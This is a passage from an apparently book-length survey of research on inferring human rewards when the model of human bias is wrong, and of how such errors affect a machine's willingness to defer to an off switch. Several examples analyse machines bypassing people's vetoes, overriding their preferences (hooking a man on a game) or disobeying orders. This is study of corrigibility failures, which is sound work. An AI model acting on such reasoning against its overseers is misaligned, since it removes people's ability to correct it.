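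Treating a short-sighted person as noisily rational is a large error, but Hong and colleagues asked how smaller errors in the model of a person affect the inferred reward. They measured the model's error by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person's real behaviour. This is the logarithm of each action's real probability divided by the probability the model gives it, averaged using the real probabilities. If a woman allows an action 80 per cent of the time and the model predicts 70 per cent, the divergence is 0.026. If the model predicts 99 per cent, it is 0.43. They measured the error in the reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters, which are the numbers that define the reward function.

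Their Theorem 2 applies whenever actions vary continuously, like the pressure on a pedal. It shows that for any human model, any set of recorded actions and any limit on the divergence, however small, there can be a person who stays within that limit in every situation, and whose most likely actions are the recorded ones, but whose reward function the machine gets badly wrong. The squared error is more than half the largest squared distance between any two reward functions the machine considers.

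Hong and colleagues give the example of a person who picks a number between 0 and 1. A hidden parameter θ, also between 0 and 1, determines whether she likes low or high numbers. If she picks 0.9, a noisily rational model puts θ near 1. But suppose people with θ below 0.001 are a billion times as likely as the model predicts to pick a number inside a window a trillionth wide around 0.9. They would still land in it less than once in a thousand choices, so the divergence is only about 0.01. Yet for a machine that accounted for this quirk, the 0.9 would be strong evidence that θ is near 0. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to affect exactly the actions the machine happened to record.

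Their Theorem 3 is the good news. Under one condition, on average over the data the machine might see,

squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × divergence

The condition is that the log probability of each action, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount c. Each action then has a single set of reward parameters that explains it best, and other parameters explain it less well the further they are from that set. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone switch from vanilla to chocolate, raising it further must not make her switch back.

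For example, if the machine in the off-switch game assumes a noise level of 1 and knows that U lies between −3 and 3, then c is about 0.045 and 2/c is about 44. Suppose an action is worth 0.85 to a woman. The model predicts that she will allow it 70 per cent of the time, but she is slightly too trusting and allows it 80 per cent of the time. The machine concludes that the action is worth 1.39. The squared error is 0.29, below the bound of 1.1.

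Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence itself for particular biases. If a person has false beliefs about what her actions do, the divergence is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × D / (1 − γ)²

where D is her largest error about the chances, added up over the possible results. If she thinks a step succeeds 75 per cent of the time when it really succeeds 70 per cent of the time, D is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount of 0.9, the bound is 2 × 4 × 1 × 0.1 / 0.01 = 80. This is too loose to constrain anything. The values of any two actions in this setting differ by at most 20, so the divergence can't exceed about 21 whatever she believes. To bring the bound below 1, her beliefs would have to be right to within about 0.06 percentage points. The bound on the reward error is looser still whenever c is below 2, because it multiplies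 this figure by 2/c.

So the case for optimism depends mostly on Hong and colleagues' experiments. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person walked past lava towards a goal whose reward the machine had to infer. A closer stopping point was worth 1, and 30 per cent of steps went astray. Hong and colleagues made the person increasingly overconfident about her steps, or increasingly impatient. The reward error grew with the divergence, but less than proportionally and without sudden jumps. They found the same in Lunar Lander, the game Reddy and colleagues used to study false beliefs. There the machine had to infer the position of the landing pad from simulated players who misjudged the power of the thrusters or had not finished learning the game.

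Hong and colleagues also recorded ten real people and trained a program to imitate their pooled play. The program tended to crash before it had moved far enough sideways, apparently because the players didn't allow for gravity. As the researchers mixed more of this program into the machine's human model, both the divergence and the error in the pad's inferred position fell.

These tests are easier than the real problem. Each has one unknown number within a known range, and the true reward is always among the possible rewards. The test with real people also improves the model in the most favourable way possible, by mixing in the behaviour it has to predict. A designer who added a plausible but mistaken theory of why people crash might not get the same steady improvement.

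Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which their condition fails. They warn that someone who relied on the bound in such a case could get catastrophically bad inferences without knowing it.

### How a small error can reverse the reward

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out which errors each of the usual human models can contain without spoiling the inferred reward function. They assume that the machine has watched a person long enough to know exactly how often she takes each action, and they check whether the inferred reward function has the same optimal policies as the true one. A policy is a rule for what to do in every situation.

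A machine that assumes noisy rationality can still infer which action is best for a person, as long as she takes the best action more often than any other in every situation. The exact pattern of her errors doesn't matter. Suppose a fear of flying lowers the share of times a woman accepts a good flight from 90 to 60 per cent. The machine still infers that the flight is good. If the share drops to 40 per cent, it wrongly infers that the flight is bad. The impatient woman at the door of the donut shop doesn't meet this condition, because she takes the donut more often although the meal is worth more to her.

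The inferred reward function may also have to rank all policies correctly, since the machine might not be able to carry out the best one. By this stricter standard, the noisily rational model tolerates only a wrong noise level, which agrees with what Milli and colleagues proved about wrong values of β. A model that assumes perfect rationality tolerates no error by either standard.

None of these models tolerates a wrong discount or a wrong belief about how the world works. But that result required the inferred reward to be exactly right, and Skalse and Abate presumed that a slightly wrong discount would give a similar reward function. In 2024 they returned to the question and measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if two functions rank all policies the same way, 1 if they rank them in opposite ways, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. Skalse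 and Abate proved that, however slightly wrong the discount is, there are reward functions for which the error in the inferred reward can reach at least 0.5.

Suppose Ana and Beth both multiply rewards at the next step by 0.9, but the machine assumes they use 0.89. Their rewards are the same, except that one route gives Beth 900 more than Ana at the first step and 1,000 less at the next. These differences cancel for Beth, since 0.9 × 1,000 = 900, so she behaves exactly as Ana does and the machine infers the same reward function for both. But at a discount of 0.89, Beth's rewards make the route worth 900 − 890 = 10 more than Ana's do. The machine's estimate of the route's value must therefore be off by at least 5 for one of them. If everything else at stake is worth about 1, that error determines what the machine does.

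A wrong belief about the chances can be just as harmful. Suppose a move gives a reward of −11 when it succeeds and 29 when it fails. Its average reward is +1 if it succeeds 70 per cent of the time, and −1 if it succeeds 75 per cent of the time. Someone who knows the 70 per cent figure treats this move like one that always gives a reward of 1. A machine that assumes 75 per cent can't tell from her behaviour which of the two moves she faces, even though it values the first at −1 and the second at +1.

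Their third result concerns small errors in the predicted behaviour, whatever the cause. With a noise level of 1, a person allows an action worth 0.01 to her 50.25 per cent of the time and an action worth −0.01 49.75 per cent of the time. An error of half a percentage point can therefore make a good action look bad. Skalse and Abate show that we can't exclude such cases by requiring reward functions to have a minimum size, because large payoffs can cancel, as Beth's did, and leave only a tiny difference to determine her choice.

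Skalse and Abate (2024), who bring these results together in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that designers will never have an error-free model of a person. Such a model, they say, would answer many of the main questions of psychology and decision science. But they accept that in Chan and colleagues' experiments, the error in the inferred reward shrinks as the model improves.

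### Treating every bias as noise

If designers can't model each bias, they could adjust the noise level for each person to absorb whatever the model leaves out. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues tested this in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2023) with demonstrations, comparisons between two options, and emergency stops. They model a stop as a noisily rational choice of when to end what the robot is doing.

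In experiments by Ghosal and colleagues, a simulated person first gives feedback while pursuing four goals that the machine already knows, which lets it estimate her noise level. The machine then infers an unknown goal from five more pieces of feedback. The researchers compared this machine with one that always assumed a noise level of 1 and one that knew the exact form of the person's errors.

When the person's errors really were random, fitting the noise level worked almost as well as knowing it. Fitting also helped when the person was short-sighted or cared only about peaks, but not when she was optimistic or pessimistic. Even where it helped, it often did much worse than using the true model of the person.

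Part of the explanation is that a short-sighted person's fitted noise level stays about the same whichever goal she pursues, so the machine can carry it over to a new goal. An optimist's varies with the goal. But a stable noise level and a good fit weren't always enough to identify the reward. When the person was extremely short-sighted, the noisily rational model matched her behaviour closely, but about equally well for all the candidate reward functions, so the machine couldn't tell which was right.

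Ghosal and colleagues found that overrating a person's rationality does much more harm than underrating it. Suppose a woman mistakenly stops an action that is worth 1 to her. A machine that assumes a noise level of 1 gives this mistake a probability of 27 per cent, so its estimate of the action's value hardly changes. A machine that assumes a noise level of 0.1 treats her as more rational and gives the mistake a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Seeing the mistake once is then enough for the machine to almost rule out the action's true value.

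Assuming too much noise mostly slows the machine's learning. Ghosal and colleagues prove that if a person never errs, her true reward function is among the best explanations of her choices at any assumed noise level. When the noise level is uncertain, they recommend assuming that people are less rational than they seem.

They also ran a study with seven people, who gave demonstrations through a deliberately slippery interface and answered comparison questions. Fitting the noise level improved what the machine learned from the demonstrations but made little difference for the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The sample is very small, and the method requires people to pursue an assigned goal. People might make different mistakes about their own goals, which they are more likely to be in denial about.

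### Why the conclusions differ

Skalse and Abate count a human model as unreliable if it fails for even one pair of reward functions. Such a pair may have to be extreme, as Beth's payoffs are. The machine's error about her route is 10, which is the gap of 0.01 between the two discounts multiplied by the payoff of 1,000 that her behaviour hides. If nobody has hidden payoffs above 10, the error is at most 0.1. Hong and colleagues assume a limit on the size of rewards, and their bounds on the divergence grow with that limit. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, but they note that the restricted set must still contain the true one.

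The two groups agree about worst cases, since Theorem 2 is as pessimistic as anything Skalse and Abate prove, but they disagree about how much weight worst cases deserve. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, show how different the average and the worst case can be. They studied machines that are wrong about which options a person considered. For example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she didn't notice the cheap one, and the machine infers that she likes flashy packaging.

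In their simulations, the median loss from this kind of error was zero, because the machine usually still chose an equally good plan. Freedman and colleagues also proved that the average loss is zero if the person would make the same choice from either set of options and the machine is equally likely to err in either direction. But the loss could be ten times as large as in the other cases when the machine and the person each considered some options that the other did not, and only the machine considered the best option. At worst, the machine inferred a reward close to the opposite of the true one.

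The groups also measure the reward error differently. If an action is worth 0.01 to someone and the machine thinks it is worth −0.01, the squared distance between parameters, which Hong and colleagues use, is 0.0004. On Skalse and Abate's scale, if this is the only choice, the two reward functions are as far apart as possible. Skalse and Abate consider the parameter distance misleading because doubling every reward changes the parameters a great deal but changes no decision. Hong and colleagues chose it because they don't know where the machine will use the reward function, and some environments can magnify any difference. A mistake of 0.02 does little harm for a single proposal, but if the machine makes 90 paperclips based on what it learned from two, an error of 0.1 in θ changes their estimated value by 9.

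Finally, Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward function fits the person's behaviour best. The assumption fails for Ana and Beth, who behave the same way but have different reward functions. Skalse and Abate object that it fails in most real problems too. Hong and colleagues avoid the issue in their experiments by leaving only one number to infer.

The optimistic result is therefore the better guide when designers know roughly what a person might value and how strongly. It doesn't extend to a machine that has to discover what people value in general, because nobody can then rule out large payoffs whose effects on a person's behaviour cancel out.

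### Reward error and the off switch

None of these experiments includes a machine that decides whether to defer, and a bound on the reward error doesn't guarantee that the machine will defer. In the evening class example, the woman's reports were 1 too high on average, with a standard deviation of 1, so c is 1 and the divergence is 0.5. Theorem 3 then limits the squared error to 1, and the error reaches that limit after many reports. The example meets the condition of the optimistic theorem, but the machine still enrols her without asking.

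A bound on the reward error does limit the harm the machine does when it bypasses her. Suppose its estimate of an action's value is never wrong by more than 0.1. If it goes ahead with an action that is bad for her, she loses at most 0.1. This holds for any systematic bias, provided the machine's estimate for that action is that accurate.

The machine can also be too confident or too unsure about the reward it infers, which Freedman and colleagues measured separately from the loss. Machines that overlooked some of the options a person had considered tended to be too confident, while machines that assumed she had considered options she hadn't tended to be too unsure. In one test, a simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, so she walked through lava to reach it, although the best route avoided both the lava and the goal. The machine drew badly wrong conclusions about her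 reward function, but it was less sure of them than it would have been with the right model. In an off-switch game, that extra doubt would give it more reason to ask her.

Chan and colleagues count it as good news that a machine can learn faster from a biased person's behaviour, but such a machine also stops asking sooner, which can weaken its incentive to defer. Ghosal and colleagues' advice has the opposite effect. If the machine in the evening class example assumed that the woman's reports and vetoes were both ten times as noisy as her reports really are, it would still be asking after 18 reports instead of stopping after the second. But it would stop soon afterwards, with the sign of the class's value still wrong.

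## Can a machine learn how people err from what they do?

Russell replies that systematic mistakes have causes, and that a machine that understands those causes can work out what the person was trying to do. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he gives the example of Lee Sedol, a Go champion who lost a match to AlphaGo. Sedol played at least one move that guaranteed his defeat, and in some such cases AlphaGo could detect this. The reasonable inference is that he wanted to win but could not calculate far enough ahead, not that he wanted to lose.

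Russell thinks that errors of this kind are unavoidable. He estimates that a person makes about 20 trillion choices of muscle movement in a lifetime, too many for anyone to compare all the lives they could lead to. People instead work within routines. Someone typing a sentence considers how to finish it, and it doesn't occur to him to burn down the house for the insurance. Emotions also affect what people do. If a frustrated mother slaps her child, a machine should usually attribute it to a loss of self-control, since she may regret it immediately. Her anger can also be evidence of what she wants. A mother who is furious about unfinished homework probably wants her daughter to do well at school.

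People make such inferences about one another all the time. Russell suggests that they use their own minds as a model, so a child can reason, "If I wanted X, I'd do just the same thing as Mum does". Machines can't do this, and Russell doubts that they will soon have a complete model of human thinking. He recommends studying the main ways people depart from rationality, and hopes that even rudimentary models would prevent the worst errors. In BBC Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us*, he admits that researchers are "mostly in the dark" about how people actually make decisions. His slides, published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), list "inverting human cognition" as a task for AI researchers, cognitive scientists and psychologists.

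Russell's reply assumes that a machine can tell which parts of a person's behaviour come from her wishes and which from her mistakes.

### One observation, two unknowns

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show that behaviour alone can't separate what people want from how they err. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which includes the person's biases and limits and turns the reward function into behaviour. The machine has to infer both from the behaviour it sees, but many different pairs fit the same behaviour, just as many pairs of numbers add up to 12.

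Armstrong and Mindermann assume the machine already knows what a person would do in every possible situation, so it has nothing left to learn by watching her. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces that behaviour.

Researchers already knew that behaviour leaves some doubt about rewards. Some ambiguities, such as the scale of the rewards, are harmless, and others disappear if the machine watches a rational person in enough different environments. But the ambiguity between planner and reward remains however many environments the machine sees.

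Uncertainty about the reward function can also lead the machine to choose a policy that does very badly. A policy's regret is how far it falls short of the best policy for a given reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the machine does, there is some reward function it can't rule out under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

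### Five explanations of a donut

For example, the woman who set out for the vegetarian cafe walks towards it from four steps away, but goes into the donut shop when she reaches its door. Each of the five explanations in the table predicts everything she does.

| Her planner | Her reward function | What a machine would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Impatient, but otherwise sensible | Meal 15, donut 10 | It should help her get past the donut shop |
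| Does the same things whatever she wants | 0 for everything | Nothing it does matters to her |
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | She never makes a mistake |
| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | Everything she does is a mistake |
| Impatient, and aims for the worst result | Meal −15, donut −10 | It should keep her away from both, and above all from the meal |

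The last row reverses both the planner and the reward function of the first. Four steps from the donut shop, the discounted values are −2 for the donut and −2.14 for the meal, so a person who aims for the lowest value heads for the meal. At the door the values are −10 and −5, so she takes the donut. Armstrong and Mindermann call the three middle explanations degenerate, because each just copies her behaviour and adds a trivial planner or reward function.

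If a person chooses one thing the day before and another at the door, the reversal is good evidence of impatience when the machine is comparing impatience with random error. It does not help the machine choose among these five explanations, because they all predict it.

Asking her doesn't settle it either. If she says the next morning that she regrets the donut, that is another action, and under the third explanation she gets a reward of 1 for saying it. In an assistance game she can also teach the machine on purpose, but the machine still needs a model of her planner to interpret the lesson. Dylan Hadfield-Menell told Filan that people's cognitive limits are probably among the biggest limits on how well they can communicate their goals, since biology and upbringing constrain what they can convey.

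Whether the machine respects the off switch depends on which explanation it adopts. Under the third explanation, her veto is always right, so the machine has no reason to bypass her. Under the fourth, she stops exactly the actions that are good for her, and in the worked example of the off-switch game, the machine acts without asking such a person.

### Why the simplest explanation is the wrong one

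Many theories fit any set of observations, and scientists usually prefer the simpler ones, a rule known as Occam's razor. The formal version measures an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and each extra bit halves the explanation's starting probability. One might expect this to make the strange explanations of the donut improbable.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that degenerate explanations are about as short as an explanation can be. In any explanation of the woman, running the planner on the reward function produces her behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. A degenerate explanation adds only a line or two of code to that description.

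The sensible explanation also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. If this takes 100 extra bits, about as much as a dozen typed characters, the sensible explanation starts out about 10³⁰ times less probable than a degenerate one. Further observation can't change this ratio, because both explanations make the same predictions.

Reversing both parts of the sensible explanation takes only two minus signs. If these add 3 bits to its length, the reversed version is one eighth as probable as the original, and a machine choosing between the two would assign an 11 per cent chance to her wanting the opposite of what she seems to want. Reversing twice restores the original, so which version is shorter depends on the programming language, and the machine could even assign the reversed version the higher probability.

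These results hold for any language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Someone could rig a language to give the sensible explanation a one-letter name, but that would be putting the answer in by hand. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is much longer than the degenerate ones, and they support this with evidence about people. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to include the size of this effect for every person and every product.

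People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study they cite, people disagreed about which choice between some gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing the arguments. A judgment about which of the woman's choices were mistakes therefore depends partly on who is judging, and the machine can't learn that from her behaviour. I find this argument persuasive but limited. The problem of the reversed explanation would remain even if the conjecture were false.

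Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem. Counting a program's running time as well as its length leaves the degenerate explanations about as simple as before. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone or the reward function alone doesn't help either, since each degenerate explanation makes one of the two trivial. Requiring the two to be equally complex rules out the three standard cases, but an explanation that uses one of them for half of the woman's life and another for the rest could still meet that requirement.

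A strange explanation of a person's behaviour can lead a machine to do harm even if the machine thinks the explanation is probably false. Suppose a man's life is worth 10 to him if he is left alone, and a machine could get him hooked on a trivial game, which would lower this to 9. The machine gives a 2 per cent probability to a reward function that agrees with his ordinary wishes as long as nobody interferes with him, but under which the life of a hooked player is worth 100. The expected value of getting him hooked is then 0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × 9 = 10.82, which is more than 10, so the machine does it. Armstrong and Mindermann use an argument of this form to show that a machine can have a reason to override people's preferences even if it is nearly sure what they are.

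### Assumptions that people share

People face the same difficulty as machines, since they too see only one another's behaviour. Yet they routinely judge what others want and when others have made a mistake, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, that they did not learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions. An example would be that people usually do roughly what gets them what they want. The name reflects a link with David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

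Russell's child reasons that Mum must want what he would want if he acted as she does. This also relies on a normative assumption, that her planner resembles his. Such assumptions could come from what Russell calls the "little bit of guidance from biology" that children have when they learn values from others, but a machine has no such guidance unless somebody supplies it.

A machine could take its assumptions about how people err from people themselves, for instance by learning from what they write. Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, compared language models' predictions with a large set of real human choices. The predictions were closer to what a rational person would choose than to what people did choose. But when the models had to infer what somebody wanted from her decisions, their answers agreed closely with people's,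 because people also tend to assume that others are rational. So a machine can learn the assumptions people share, but these include the mistaken assumption that others are more rational than they are, which makes a bias look like a preference.

Armstrong and Mindermann sketch another approach, looking at how a decision comes about. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only one hand, an unlikely one, could beat hers, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and be going by the odds, or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and take his confidence as a sign that he will. Both explanations fit the call, though their reward functions are exact opposites.

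If we could see inside Alice's brain that she estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they favour her, it would be clear that she wants the money. If we saw that she judges Bob's hand by his manner and calls when she expects to lose, it would be clear that she wants Bob. This evidence goes beyond behaviour, but somebody still has to decide which part of a brain represents the chance of winning. Armstrong and Mindermann expect this to be difficult, because nothing in a brain is labelled with what it represents.

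### Learning the planner from data

Shortly after Armstrong and Mindermann's result, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues at Berkeley tested how much a machine could learn about human bias with only mild assumptions. Their 2019 paper, *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, begins with a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. A machine that attributed this to impatience might infer that he enjoys writing through the night. It might then delete the draft so that he could enjoy writing it again.

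Shah and colleagues don't want to guess which bias is at work, so they let a neural network learn the planner. The network is built to carry out a rough version of the Bellman update, and training can adjust how it does so. They assume that the person plans in the same way in similar tasks, and then add one of two further assumptions:

- In the first method, the machine knows what the person wants in some tasks. It learns her planner from 7,000 of these, then uses the planner to infer her rewards in 1,000 others.
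- In the second method, the machine knows none of her rewards but assumes that she is close to rational. It first trains the network to imitate a perfectly rational planner, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit what she does in 8,000 tasks.

Both extra assumptions are normative, since neither comes from watching her.

The simulated people moved around small grids with seven rewarding or harmful squares. Some were rational, and others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, naive hyperbolic discounters or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters. Each type had a version with random errors and one without. The machine inferred each person's rewards and planned the best route for them. Its score was the percentage of the highest available reward that the route earned. The table averages the results over the six types.

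| Method | Score, people without random errors | Score, people with random errors | Share of actions predicted in new grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect rationality | 87% | 47% | 59% |
| Network that assumes noisy rationality | 75% | 85% | 59% |
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 87% | 92% | 60% |
| Learned planner, rational starting point | 87% | 86% | 61% |
| Learned planner, no rational starting point | 3% | 3% | 69% |
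| Exact calculation that assumes near-rationality | 96% | 48% | 24% |

The fifth row is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. With no assumption about how rational the person was, the network predicted her actions better than any other method, for every type of person, but learned almost nothing about what she wanted. The exact calculation predicted only about a quarter of her actions, but found nearly all the reward when she made no random errors. Prediction is a harsh test here because several actions are often equally good, but a designer who chose among these methods by predictive accuracy would have picked the one that learned least about what she wanted.

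Shah and colleagues conclude that learning the planner can work better than assuming the wrong one, but that the loss from using an approximate network outweighs the gain. When the person was rational, exact calculation scored 98 per cent and the learned planners scored 87 to 89 per cent. Shah and colleagues expect better networks to narrow the gap, and for now recommend a middle course between learning everything from data and building in what psychologists know.

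When people made no random errors, the learned planners scored no higher on average than a network that assumed people were rational. Much of the overall advantage of learning therefore came from coping with random errors. The clearest exception was hyperbolic discounters who also made random errors. For them, the method with known rewards scored about 99 per cent, and the network that assumed noisy rationality scored about 76. So the machine can learn a systematic bias from data in at least one case, provided it is told what people wanted in thousands of similar tasks.

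That condition is hard to meet outside a simulation. Shah and colleagues concede that people probably have different biases in different tasks, because they use rules of thumb that suit each one. Reddy and colleagues also relied on tasks with known goals, as did Ghosal and colleagues, but neither group tried to learn an arbitrary planner.

### Predicting a choice and judging it

Machines have since become much better at predicting what people do. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz et al., 2025) describes Centaur, a language model trained on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than psychologists' existing models did in nearly every experiment. Critics doubt that it works the way a mind does, noting that it can repeat far longer strings of digits than people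 can.

Even if the critics are wrong and a later version of Centaur predicts everybody perfectly, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would apply to it in full, because it would have the same information their machine has at the start. It could predict how people's answers to the disease problem change with the wording, but it couldn't identify which answer, if either, was a mistake.

Knowing why someone made a choice doesn't always show whether it was a mistake. Russell describes an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman in which people put a hand in water at 14 degrees Celsius for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water was a degree warmer. Most people chose to repeat the longer trial, although it included all the discomfort of the shorter one and more. Kahneman's explanation is that memory records the worst and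 last moments of an experience and largely ignores how long it took.

If that is right, a machine could learn the cause and predict the choice, but it would still be unclear whether it should give people the shorter trial. Kahneman says that the remembering self "simply made a mistake", yet he also thinks that no theory of well-being can ignore what people want. Russell points out that no law requires people to value an experience by adding up its moments. He sees the same difficulty with nudges, such as when an employer changes how it presents a choice so that staff save more for retirement. If they keep saving after the nudge is gone, either their preferences have changed or their planner has, and Russell thinks it is probably a bit of both.

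Russell's reply to the problem of bias works best when everybody already agrees on the goal. Sedol's moves don't rule out that he wanted to lose at Go and was very bad at losing. We rule it out by assuming that Go players want to win, and AlphaGo's designers would have had no trouble supplying that assumption. Once a machine has a goal like that, it can learn from a person's moves how she falls short of it, and so correct for her errors elsewhere. I think this part of Russell's reply holds up. But his third principle, that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about preferences, needs an addition, because somebody also has to tell the machine how to interpret that behaviour.

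The weak assumption that people are close to rational helps a lot when their errors are mild. In simulations by Shah and colleagues, starting from a rational planner raised the score from 3 per cent to about 86 per cent, but most of the simulated people acted sensibly most of the time. The assumption does not help with Bob, the smoker in denial, because the explanation closest to rationality is that he values smoking.

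It doesn't help with the evening class either. The machine there needs to learn that the woman's reports are 1 too high on average, and it could learn this by the method with known rewards if somebody knew what several other classes were worth to her. If she overrates them all equally, the machine could subtract 1 from each report and would rightly leave her at home. The obvious way to find out what they were worth is to ask her as she comes out of each one. That assumes she judges a class better just after it than before it. Most people would accept this, but the people who chose more cold water were also judging an experience they had just had.

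## Can the machine stay open to correction when it may be wrong about human error?

The machine that enrolled the woman in an evening class went wrong because it ruled out the possibility that her reports were biased. It could have avoided this mistake without knowing how she errs. Several proposals try to keep a machine correctable even when it lacks a correct account of human bias. Some keep the original reason for deferring, which is that a person's decision is evidence about what is good for her. Others give the machine a different reason to defer.

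### Allowing for a bias of unknown size

Suppose the machine assumes that each of the woman's reports is the class's value to her, plus a bias that is the same every time, plus a random error. Its starting beliefs about the class's value and the bias are both normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It then hears 99 reports that average 0.5.

The class's value and her bias explain the 0.5 equally well, so the machine attributes half of it to each. Its estimate of the class's value settles near 0.25, with a variance of about 0.5. This is almost exactly what it would have concluded from a single report by someone it assumed was unbiased. By the break-even formula, it now asks her if her noise level is below about 1, whereas the limit was 0.01 before. If it assumes her vetoes are perfect, Δ is 0.176 instead of 7 billionths.

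The result depends on how large a bias the machine allows for. If its belief about the bias has standard deviation τ, and n reports average 0.5, the highest noise level at which it asks the human is τ² + 1/n. The table shows what it believes after 99 reports.

| Standard deviation of the bias it allows for | Mean of its belief about the class | Standard deviation | Chance the class is good for her, in its view | Highest β at which it asks |
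|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | Over 99.9999% | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 99.98% | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 81% | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 64% | 1.01 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 54% | 4.01 |

The second machine allows for so little bias that it still enrols her without asking unless her vetoes are nearly perfect. The last machine learns almost nothing from 99 reports. Designers therefore need a rough idea of how badly people misjudge things, and underestimating it is the more dangerous mistake.

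The drawback is that the machine stays uncertain however many reports of this kind it gets. With a standard deviation of 1 for the bias, the variance of its estimate can't fall below 0.5. Suppose the woman is unbiased, the class is worth 0.5 to her, and her vetoes have a noise level of 0.5. She turns the class down by mistake 27 per cent of the time, so she loses 0.13 on average because the machine asks. But if the class is worth −0.5, asking reduces her average loss from 0.5 to 0.13. The machine can't tell these two cases apart, so asking is a reasonable compromise.

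All this assumes that her veto doesn't share the bias of her reports, for instance because she sees the class clearly on the evening itself. If the machine believes that the same bias affects both, the limit on β falls back to 1/n, its value before the machine allowed for bias. After 99 reports it can predict her answer almost perfectly, so it has nothing to gain by asking. It remains unsure whether the class is good for her, but she can't help it find out.

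The machine is also protected only against the kinds of bias it allows for. Suppose it must choose between two classes for her and assumes that she overrates every class by the same unknown amount. Over 99 reports on each, she rates pottery 0.5 and Spanish 1.5 on average. The shared bias cancels out of the comparison, so the machine becomes almost certain that Spanish is better for her, with an estimated difference seven standard deviations above zero. But she may overrate only Spanish, because she pictures herself speaking it fluently by the summer. If she overrates it by 2, Spanish is worth −0.5 to her and pottery 0.5.

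This proposal rescues the original argument, because the machine still defers in order to learn from her answer.

### Checking the model against her orders

A machine could instead look for signs that its model of a person is wrong, and go back to obeying her when it finds them. Milli and colleagues propose such a test. The machine needs one because disobeying her orders helps her only if its model is roughly right.

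The test relies on a property of robots that ignore prior beliefs and act on whichever reward function makes the person's orders most probable. Such a robot will follow a single order as long as some reward function in its model makes that order the best choice. The proof also requires a generous cap on the size of the rewards. A robot with prior beliefs may refuse even a first order. So if the first kind of robot would refuse an order considered in isolation, its model is probably missing something.

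For example, suppose a robot believes that a woman judges hotels only by comfort and location. One hotel is poor on both, one is average on both and one is good on both. She wants the average one because it takes dogs, and she orders the robot to book it. No weighting of comfort and location makes the average hotel the best of the three, so the robot can't explain her order.

In the test, the robot obeys a person's first ten orders, whatever they are. For each one, it also works out what it would have done if that had been the only order it had ever heard. If too many of these choices differ from her orders, it keeps obeying her. Otherwise it starts to act on its own estimate of what she wants. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots that overlooked some of what the person cared about did better for her with the test than without it, and robots that overlooked nothing did equally well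 either way.

After a failed test, the robot gives up correcting her mistakes, including those it could have recognised. A passed test shows little about bias, since a biased order usually makes sense under some reward function. The impatient woman who orders a donut at the shop door looks just like someone who prefers donuts. The test would miss her change of mind even if she had ordered the vegetarian meal the day before, because it considers each order separately. It would catch someone who always picks the middle hotel because she distrusts extremes, but only because no reward function in the robot's model explains that habit.

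Carey's example of a robot that can't tell two actions apart shows that a faulty model can still make perfect predictions. He concludes more generally that a machine protected against some kinds of modelling error will still resist correction when it makes other kinds.

A natural improvement would be to test how well the model predicts people, and to prefer the model that predicts best. But Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that a model can predict behaviour better and still be worse for inferring what people want. In their example, there are two possible reward functions and three possible actions, and the data consist of nine actions by people whose reward functions are known. The first model makes the observed actions four times as probable as the second does. But when each model works backwards from the actions to the reward functions, the first gives all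 nine correct answers a joint probability of 0.125 and the second gives them 0.148. (The paper misprints the last figure, but its conclusion holds.)

The original argument still applies to a robot that passes Milli and colleagues' test. A robot that fails obeys because its designers told it to, rather than because it has something to learn. Milli and colleagues recommend that robots err on the side of obedience until their models are better.

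### Reading her actions as signals

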